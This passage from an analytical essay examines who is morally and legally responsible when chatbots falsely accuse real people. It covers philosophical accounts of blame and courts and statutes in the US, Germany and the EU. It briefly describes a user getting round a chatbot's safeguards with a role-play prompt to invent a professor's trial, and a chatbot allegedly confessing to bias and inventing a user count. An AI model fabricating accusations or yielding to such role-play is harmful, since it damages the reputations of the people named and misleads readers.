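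Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to it, however slightly, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. This holds even if they took every reasonable precaution. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous to treat the death as none of his business. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to an explanation from the driver. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because so many people have to answer for what it does.

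The obligation condition limits who is responsible in this sense. Martin Bernklau's court reports may have helped cause Copilot's accusations against him, but a reporter has no duty to prevent a chatbot from confusing him with the defendants. OpenAI and Microsoft do have a duty to guard against false accusations by their products, so by Kiener's standard they owe Turley an answer whether or not they were careless. Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine moral responsibility, and one could say the lorry driver's explanation is a matter of decency. Either way, a company isn't entitled to ignore the person harmed just because nobody is to blame.

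A person who owes an explanation may also be out of reach. *Find the Gap* argues that organisations in which many people contribute to an outcome often shield even their human members from the people their systems harm. Holmen can't easily identify who made the decisions behind ChatGPT's answer about him, let alone ask them to explain.

### A user who repeats a false answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her son's new football coach and reads that he was convicted of assault. She warns the other parents in good faith, but the claim is false. She helped spread it and could have kept it to herself, so only the knowledge condition is in doubt. Her ignorance excuses her if she had no duty to check.

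There is a good case that she did. The claim did the coach little damage while only she had read it, and she was the last person who could have stopped it from reaching the others. Chatbot companies warn about errors, and she could have looked for a court report or asked the club. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* says that users shouldn't take a model's answer as proof that it is true, and should check references against primary sources where possible. People who publish a model's text as their own may be even more responsible. *The Ethics of Generative AI* describes the view that people who write with AI can be blamed for its mistakes but don't deserve as much praise for its successes.

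This is convincing for accusations, because they can ruin someone's life, but less so for small facts such as a shop's opening hours. Checking everything would make a chatbot almost useless, and she can't tell from a general warning which answer to doubt. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites research that treats a program's advice as a "credence good", whose quality users can't observe directly. Users judge it by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone, which a chatbot's answer can have whether or not it is true. The developer trained the model to write this way and offers it to the public as a source of answers. The woman's share of the blame therefore doesn't remove the developer's, just as one assassin's guilt doesn't reduce the other's.

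Blaming the nearest person can also protect others who had more control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a moral crumple zone protects an automated system by placing responsibility for its failure on a human operator who had limited control over it. An editor who has to approve 300 machine-written articles a day would be in that position if one defamed somebody and her employer blamed her alone. The football mother is not in that position, because she could have taken as long as she liked before sending her message.

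Singhal thinks AI safety rules now do the reverse, shifting blame from the people behind the model to the model itself. A newspaper does the same on a small scale if it prints a false story and explains only that the chatbot got it wrong.

### A user who provokes one

Some users generate falsehoods on purpose. A student with a grudge could tell a chatbot to play a court reporter and describe a professor's invented trial for harassment, and then post the result as news. He would meet all three conditions, because he helped to cause the accusation, decided to publish it and knew it was false. The claim that no individual in the loop meets all three is therefore wrong. He would still be to blame even though the model supplied the words and a crawler later copied them.

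The developer may share the blame if a simple role-play request can get around its safeguards. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* holds users responsible for deceptive prompts, but it also expects developers to build models that resist manipulation. It says that sharing responsibility does not make any party less responsible, which fits this case well.

Provoking a falsehood can also be useful. The Washington Post's reporters asked Bing Eugene Volokh's question, and its false answer exposed a serious fault. Daniel Griffin took a bigger risk when he posted chatbots' summaries of a nonexistent paper on his blog, and Bing then treated the paper as real. He had little reason to expect this in 2023, but someone who repeated the experiment now would know about the danger and could at least mark each false passage clearly.

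The team that invented the disease bixonimania published its fake studies on purpose, so it needed a stronger justification. Its findings about chatbots and careless citation may provide one. The team also included plain signs that the studies were fake, which counts in its favour, although other researchers still cited the studies.

### A rater who prefers a pleasing falsehood

A rater's duty to other people depends on the job. If the developer asks only which answer is better, a rater who sincerely prefers the false one has done the job. If the developer asks for accuracy and pays for time to check, a careless choice is a small fault, but the rater is hardly to blame for an accusation that a model writes a year later. A rater who knowingly rewards a lie about a real person out of spite is more to blame, although the effect on the model is just as small.

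In the earlier example with 1,000 raters, removing one of the 600 who prefer the false answer changes that answer's final frequency by about 0.2 percentage points. A developer who corrected for the raters' preference in every round could prevent the entire 35.8-point rise, about 170 times as much.

This is a good reason to ask the developer rather than the rater to fix the problem, but it doesn't prove that the developer is at fault. To correct a false answer, the developer has to know it is false, and perhaps nobody has reported it. The correction might also be expensive or make other answers worse. A developer is to blame if it failed to act when it knew enough, or should have known enough, and could have fixed the problem without unreasonable expense or harm to other answers.

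The comparison is also between one rater and an entire company. If all 600 raters had stayed away, the false answer would have disappeared, so together they had more power over it than the developer had through its correction. But they are strangers with no way to make decisions together, so it would be unfair to blame each of them for failing to do what only the whole group could do. A company can make joint decisions, which is why blaming it as a group is less strange.

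### A developer that releases a known falsehood again

Suppose a man sends a developer proof that its chatbot falsely calls him a murderer. The developer confirms the mistake, but a year later it releases a new model that makes the same accusation. The developer helped cause the harm, chose the data and the release date, and knew about this particular falsehood, so the issue is no longer whether it could foresee such errors in general.

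Developers can point to real limits on their control. A training corpus contains trillions of tokens, most of them written by other people, some of whom were wrong or lying. No company can check every statement, and the false ones it collects may not be its own. A falsehood is hard to remove even after someone reports it, because edits to the model can fade and paraphrases get past filters.

These are good excuses for not catching the accusation before anyone complained, but they are much weaker afterwards. Asking the new model a few dozen questions about the man costs almost nothing compared with training it. If the model repeats the accusation, the developer can block the answers it knows about, or have the model decline questions about him until there is a better fix. That someone else made the claim first is not much of a defence either, since a newspaper that reprints a story it knows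 to be false is also to blame. The developer also partly chooses the scale of the problem. For example, xAI chose to publish an encyclopedia that Grok writes, and could have started with fewer articles and more checking.

How much blame the developer deserves depends on how it responded to the complaint. If it tested the new model thoroughly and the accusation still appeared only in response to a phrasing nobody had tried, it did most of what one could reasonably ask, though it still owes the man an explanation. If it ignored the complaint, it is plainly to blame.

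Responsibility is harder to assign if the complaint got lost inside the company, so that the employee who read it had no say over training and the engineers who trained the new model never heard about it. Then perhaps no single employee meets all three conditions, although the company as a whole had the knowledge and the control. According to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), Philip Pettit calls this a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

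Pettit and Christian List have argued that organised groups can be agents in their own right, partly because a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Suppose a board of three decides each of three questions by majority vote, and releases a model only if all three answers are yes.

| | Have we tested for known complaints? | Does the filter work? | Are the new data clean? | Should we release the model? |
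|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every member thinks the model isn't ready, but each question gets two yes votes, so the board releases it. If the model then repeats the accusation, the decision seems to belong to the board more than to any of its three members.

Braham and van Hees think such conclusions are too hasty. In this example, each member had a serious doubt about the model, and any of them could have asked for a vote on the release itself. A person can also be to blame for following a procedure that leads to a result everyone thinks is wrong.

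Blaming the company can be unjust to members who did not cause the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long-running controversy over how to hold a group responsible without this injustice. Thompson argues that one can fine or condemn a company without first settling whether it is a moral agent. But he objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because individuals suffer the consequences and have to carry out the reforms.

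List has also suggested that some AI systems might be responsible in a similar way to group agents. This seems unhelpful for today's chatbots. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that holding something responsible is pointless if other people's reactions can't affect it, and that current systems can't be affected in this way. Blaming the chatbot would also make it easier for the company to avoid answering the man.

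### Responsibility for the next version

To keep complaints from getting lost, Thompson proposes that an organisation should not only look for those who made past mistakes but also appoint particular people to watch for weaknesses in its structure and recommend or make changes. They have to be independent enough to resist pressure and well informed enough to notice dangerous patterns early. These requirements can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often depend on it or have friends there. Thompson admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people, though with clearer duties. At a developer, one such person could keep a list of confirmed falsehoods and have the authority to delay a model that repeats them. If a known false accusation then returned because nobody had tested for it, it would be clear who should explain the failure.

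No single office can oversee the whole loop, which also runs through websites, crawlers, users and rival developers. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young dealt with a similar difficulty in her work on structural injustice, which results from many people's ordinary and accepted actions. One of her examples is the clothing industry, where shoppers help sustain sweatshops by buying clothes in the normal way. Young thought such people are usually not to blame for the injustice but share a responsibility to work with others to change the system that produces it. In her view, people who have more power or benefit more should generally do more.

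If Young's idea of shared responsibility is applied to the loop, users would have to report false answers, and raters would have to object to instructions that favour pleasing ones. Developers, who have the most power over their models and earn money from them, would have to do much more, including cooperating with rivals on labels and corrections. A company could misuse the idea to spread its own blame among everyone else, but Young wanted shared responsibility for the future to supplement ordinary blame. A developer who ignores a proven complaint is therefore still to blame for ignoring it, even if many other people also have work to do.

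## What courts and statutes say

The outcome of a case depends heavily on which law applies. A court can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood without deciding that anyone is to blame, and it can reject a claim against a careless company because the victim can't prove a loss. Defamation law is the obvious choice for someone a chatbot has falsely accused, but European rules on data and products may also apply, and the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops.

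### Two American defamation cases

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's memorandum, sets out what an American plaintiff has to show. The defendant must have communicated a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to someone else, been at fault, and harmed the plaintiff's reputation. For a private person, fault generally means negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a legal term meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

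Defamation law in the United States requires that a false statement reach someone other than the person it is about, which already excludes some victims. Arve Hjalmar Holmen received a false murder accusation when he asked ChatGPT about himself, so to sue there he would need evidence that someone else had also received it.

Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia on 19 May 2025. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT falsely answered that Walters was a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. She gave three independent grounds, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains.

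The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had received a warning from ChatGPT that it couldn't open his link, and OpenAI warned in its terms of use that output could be inaccurate. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce false information before, and he had the real complaint to compare with the answer. He testified that he didn't believe the answer at first and confirmed within about 90 minutes that it was false.

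Cason also found no fault. Walters offered no evidence of negligence, while OpenAI presented expert testimony about its efforts to reduce hallucinations. Cason rejected the argument that releasing a model known to hallucinate is enough to establish fault. Finally, Walters could not recover damages because he admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

If the reader had been the mother who believed a chatbot's story about a football coach and warned the other parents, the court's grounds about belief and harm would have been much weaker. The ruling on fault could still have protected OpenAI. Under that ruling, a developer gets credit for reducing errors in general, even if it never tested how often its model invents crimes when users ask about private people.

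Robby Starbuck, a conservative filmmaker and activist, has got further against Google. On 24 July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) denied the company's motion to dismiss his Delaware case. At this stage, before the parties have to exchange evidence, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win, a test that is especially easy to pass in Delaware. Adams therefore did not decide whether Google is liable, or whether its systems wrote what Starbuck says they wrote.

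Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Most accuse him of sexual assault, abuse, harassment or stalking, and some mention an ex-wife who, he says, doesn't exist. One claims he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

Four of the 22 outputs place Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He had sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had produced the same claim. Coverage of that lawsuit could have put his name next to the riot on pages that Google's systems later used. Jonathan Turley's denial had a similar effect with Bing. Both companies' models could also have generated the claim from associations with his politics. The opinion contains no evidence for either explanation, and Adams made no finding about training data or a feedback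 loop.

### Who at Google has to know

Starbuck says he complained long before these outputs appeared. In December 2023 he posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, that the company's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him the same day and they exchanged emails. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department later received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, the second of them two days before the first of the 22 outputs. Adams had not seen the letters, so she did not know which false statements they identified.

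The complaints could help prove actual malice, but American law makes it hard to attribute knowledge to a company. The plaintiff has to show that the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. The rule developed for publishers such as newspapers, where a plaintiff can ask what a particular editor knew. At Google, a lawyer may have read the complaints while engineers controlled the model.

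Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs, especially because running such tools is "certainly a team effort". She left the matter for discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. If the lawyers never told anyone who could act, Starbuck might lose even though Google as a whole had both the knowledge and the control, and the rule would reproduce Philip Pettit's problem of "no hands".

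Starbuck isn't suing over Bard's statements, although Claims Journal reported the ruling as if he were. Adams still took the old posts about Bard into account, partly because Google had combined Bard with Gemini in February 2024, so that the two "may share a defamatory design". Adams treated this as a reason not to ignore the posts at an early stage, but did not find that Gemini had inherited anything from Bard. A shared design also need not involve shared training data.

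Google also blamed the user's prompts, though not for the 22 accusations. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated statements acknowledging a deliberate bias against people whom the company's executives disagree with politically. Google asked the judge to infer that manipulative prompts had produced these statements. The judge refused, because at this stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour.

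For the same reason, she accepted the AI's alleged statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Both answers are weak evidence because a chatbot normally has no access to records of other people's conversations and can't determine its designers' intentions from its weights. It may have invented both the confession and the number. Google's logs should show much more reliably how many people saw the accusations.

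Adams distinguished Walters's case mainly because it was decided at a later stage of the litigation, when Cason had evidence of what OpenAI's warnings said and how Riehl reacted to them. Adams had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw, so she did not decide whether those warnings protect the company. Delaware law also doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement. Google may still win on any of these points later.

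### A company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, can cite the kind of harm that Walters could not. Google's AI Overview said that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit, and Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited mentioned one. PPC Land reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and that it sued Google in March 2025. One customer pulled out of a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

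The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River has evidence of financial losses and appears not to be a public figure. If a court agrees that Wolf River is a private figure, the company may have to prove only negligence. Wolf River estimates its damages at $110 million to $210 million.

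No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. The company tried to move the case from state to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, waiting almost three months after it received a letter that claimed $24.7 million in damages. In January 2026 a federal judge therefore sent the case back to Minnesota's state court, where it was still in pre-trial the following month.

Other cases may never produce a public ruling. Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, by joining true statements about both men with the word "However". A court sent the educator's lawsuit against Microsoft to private arbitration in 2024. Starbuck settled his case against Meta in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

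American courts also have to settle how to apply Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects website operators from liability for content that somebody else provides. A developer whose model copied a rumour from a blog could argue that the blogger provided it. That argument is much weaker if the model itself put the claim together. The corpus loop could produce cases in between, where one company's model invents an accusation and another company's model repeats it.

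### German injunctions

German courts have acted faster, partly because they can prohibit a false statement without finding anyone at fault. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating a series of claims about two publishing companies. When someone searched for one company's name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), Google's AI Overview began with "Yes", followed by the accusation that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about businesses unrelated to the publishers. As with Martin Bernklau, the AI had apparently turned a text about someone else's conduct into an accusation against the wrong party.

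The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own structure and wording and contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. German law has long treated ordinary search engines more leniently, because nobody can expect them to investigate every page they list. The judges did not extend this leniency to AI Overviews, because Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them, and users could navigate the internet without overviews.

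Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was self-contained and gave readers no reason to doubt it. They added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources. The user's choice of the word "scam" did not shift responsibility either, because the publishers objected to the answer, not the search.

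The Munich judges also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, there might be nobody to hold responsible for a false statement that took some work to check. The judges used the absence of another author as a reason to hold Google liable, though people sometimes argue that nobody is responsible for a generated text because it has no human author.

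By then Google was showing different overviews, but the court still granted the injunction because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. Google now risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling is preliminary and awards no damages, which normally require fault under German law. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

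The Hamburg regional court used similar powers in September 2025 when it prohibited xAI from spreading a false statement about a German association through Grok's account on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. The same month, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about a Google AI Overview because it did not consider the overview false when read as a whole, PPC Land reports. The court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview.

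A more recent case closely resembles Bernklau's. In August 2026 a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode had attributed another former professor's suspension and criminal conviction to him. He complained the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Aachen regional court then prohibited the false answers in urgent proceedings.

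A Berlin court reached a different conclusion on 1 June 2026, holding that Google was not making the statements in its AI summaries itself because users understand them as drawn from other people's websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling on reputation. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that companies might suppress too much if courts treat every generated sentence as the company's own. That risk is real, but it is a weaker objection to the Munich ruling, which concerned claims that the cited pages did not support and that Google had been told about.

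### The AI Act and feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the feedback loop. It applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and must address any such loop with suitable measures.

A program that ranks job applicants and retrains every month on the people it recommended would be a clear example. If it favoured men in January, retraining on those recommendations would lead it to favour them again in February. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with credit scoring, education and parts of policing and justice.

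The rule covers much less of the corpus loop. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it answers questions about people. Its weights usually stay fixed between updates, and a successor trained from scratch is arguably a new system rather than an old one that has continued to learn. Because the rule addresses biased outputs, it may also not cover an isolated false accusation, even if the accusation enters a later model's training data.

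Article 10 partly fills the gap for high-risk systems. It requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, particularly where outputs influence future inputs. The duty applies whether or not the finished system keeps learning. A developer that built a hiring tool on a chatbot model would have to look for biases in the data used for the tool.

Neither duty applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The Munich judges noted that it lets people complain to a supervisory authority and leaves their other legal remedies intact.

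### Chatbots as products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product, so the developer of an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that could cover some models with downloadable weights.

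Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be very hard without access to a model's training data. The directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite.

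Under the directive, manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under their control. This exception applies more clearly to chatbots, which developers run on their own servers and can change at any time, than to downloaded weights, which developers can't update on someone else's computer.

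However, the directive provides no remedy for most of the falsehoods discussed so far. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not damage to reputation. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not lead to liability by themselves. Only natural persons can claim, so a company like Wolf River could not.

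Even a physical injury might not be enough to make a developer liable. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive similarly states in its preamble that information is not a product. A developer could rely on this if its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The injured user could reply that producing answers is the software's function, whereas a newspaper is a physical object that only carries the advice.

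### The duty to keep personal data accurate

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits Holmen's situation better. It requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Holmen doesn't have to prove that anyone else read or believed the murder story, or that a particular person at OpenAI knew about it. The GDPR protects only natural persons, which is why the Munich publishers couldn't rely on it.

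Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 with the help of the digital rights group noyb. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, adjust the model to stop producing inaccurate results about him, and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and had stopped repeating the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model and that a small warning about mistakes doesn't satisfy the law.

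The outcome of the complaint may depend on which country's authority handles it. An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong, went from Austria to Ireland because OpenAI had named its Irish subsidiary as the provider of ChatGPT in Europe. noyb directed Holmen's complaint at the American company to avoid a similar transfer. There was still no decision or fine when *When AI Fails, What's Next?* covered the case in 2026.

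The birthday case shows how difficult compliance could be. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date inside the model and could only block answers, which would also have blocked other information about the person. If Kalai and colleagues are right, models will inevitably guess many such dates wrong unless they learn to abstain. A regulator could therefore decide that training a model to say "I don't know" about private people is one of the reasonable steps the GDPR requires.

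### When a group pattern is the evidence

In discrimination law, a group pattern can be good evidence about the system that produced it, even though it is poor evidence that a particular person committed a crime. Suppose a hiring program recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 equally qualified women, so that the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 percent is generally evidence of an adverse effect.

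The difference could still be chance, so one can compare it with the variation that chance would normally produce. If the program treated both groups alike, the best estimate of its overall rate would be 51 percent, and the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.49 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.071$$

The actual difference of 0.18 is about two and a half times as large. American courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

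Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), applicants don't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer has to justify the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. EU law similarly prohibits indirect discrimination. The women would therefore have a claim even if nobody chose the bias and the model acquired it over several rounds of training on synthetic text, and they wouldn't have to trace it to a source. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, but applicants can still bring them in court.

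The pattern doesn't show which women lost out. If the program had recommended women at the same rate as men, it would have recommended 18 more, but any of the 58 women it rejected might have been among them. American courts have sometimes dealt with this by calculating the group's total lost pay and dividing it among the members.

Courts don't accept group patterns for every purpose. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped an employer from charging women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. It held that a true generalisation about women did not justify treating each woman as average. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court upheld a death sentence despite a study that found killers of white victims in Georgia were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of Black victims. McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had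 acted with a discriminatory purpose, and the Court found the statistics insufficient to prove it.

Employers are the usual defendants in employment discrimination cases, but developers can also face claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. A chatbot's false accusation isn't discrimination in itself, but it could contribute to unlawful discrimination if, for example, an employer relied on a tool that invented criminal records more often for people with foreign names.

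### Dividing liability by market share

A false accusation can pass through so many models and websites that nobody can tell where it began. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriages, while pregnant with her, and Sindell developed tumours years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which one had made the doses her mother took.

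The court allowed her to sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Unless a company could prove that it did not make the drug in question, it would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market. The companies had all used the same formula, so a firm with 20 percent of sales had probably caused about 20 percent of the injuries. Over many lawsuits, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

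It is tempting to apply this to an untraceable falsehood, since its victim is equally blameless for the missing evidence. But chatbots are not identical. Let $s_i$ be developer $i$'s share of the model-written text on the web, and $r_i$ how often its text contains false accusations. If one picks a false accusation at random, the probability that developer $i$'s model wrote it is

$$\frac{s_i r_i}{\sum_j s_j r_j}$$

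This equals the market share only if every $r_i$ is the same, as it roughly was for DES. Suppose three developers supply 50, 30 and 20 percent of the text. The first two make one false accusation per thousand pages, and the third makes six. The third is responsible for 60 percent of the accusations, but dividing liability by market share would charge it for only 20 percent. The more careful developers would pay for some of its mistakes, and it would have less reason to improve. A court could use error rates instead, but no one has measured them for published text.

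The causal history also differs. Sindell's mother presumably took pills from one manufacturer or a few. In the corpus loop, one model may generate a false claim, a website may publish it, and a second model may repeat it, so all three contribute to the same harm in sequence. Market share doesn't measure how much each contributed. Some contributors did nothing wrong, and it would be odd to hold a newspaper liable for accurate crime reports that a model mixed up.

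Victims of AI-generated falsehoods can often identify someone to sue more easily than Sindell could. Wolf River may never learn how Google's system came to write about a lawsuit, but it knows that Google displayed the claim. American courts have mostly refused to apply market-share liability to products other than DES, and they have little reason to extend it to a victim who can sue the company that delivered the falsehood. Market-share liability might be more useful when many people have heard a rumour and nobody remembers which chatbot it came from, although the plaintiff would still have to show that chatbots had spread it.

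### Complaints, warnings and prompts

A complaint, a warning label or a provocative prompt has different effects under these laws.

| Law | A complaint to the company | A warning about errors | The user's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| American defamation law | Can help prove actual malice if it reached the people responsible | Helped OpenAI against Walters; undecided in Starbuck's case | The reader's knowledge can defeat a claim, and anyone who repeats the falsehood may be liable |
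| German injunctions | The Munich court left open whether one is necessary, since Google had received two | Being able to check the links did not excuse Google | Searching for "scam" did not shift responsibility |
| GDPR | Not necessary for the accuracy duty, but a request for correction normally requires a reply within a month | noyb considers it insufficient; no ruling yet in Holmen's case | Unsettled where a user deliberately provokes a falsehood |
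| Product Liability Directive | Not necessary | Cannot make a defective product safe or exclude liability by contract | The victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Not necessary | Does not replace measures against the loop | Deployers have separate duties to follow instructions and monitor the system |
| Discrimination law | Not necessary for disparate impact | No defence to an unjustified disparity | An employer that relies on the tool remains liable |

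Complaints matter most under laws that require fault, so victims have good reason to complain early and in writing, and companies have an incentive to make complaining difficult. Google told the Munich publishers that it couldn't process a complaint sent to its email address and directed them to an online form. More than a week after their first letter, a search still produced a similar overview. The Munich court counted both messages, so sending the publishers to the form didn't help Google. Under the American rule, a form that never reaches the people in charge of a model could make it easier to prove that they didn't know about the falsehood.

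Prompts deserve more weight when a user deliberately seeks a falsehood. If a student asks a chatbot for a mock court report about his professor and posts it as news, he is an obvious defendant. Quinn Emanuel points out that the chat would record what he asked for, what he received and what he did next. That record could also help the developer show that he had requested fiction, though it would help much less if he had asked only who the professor was.
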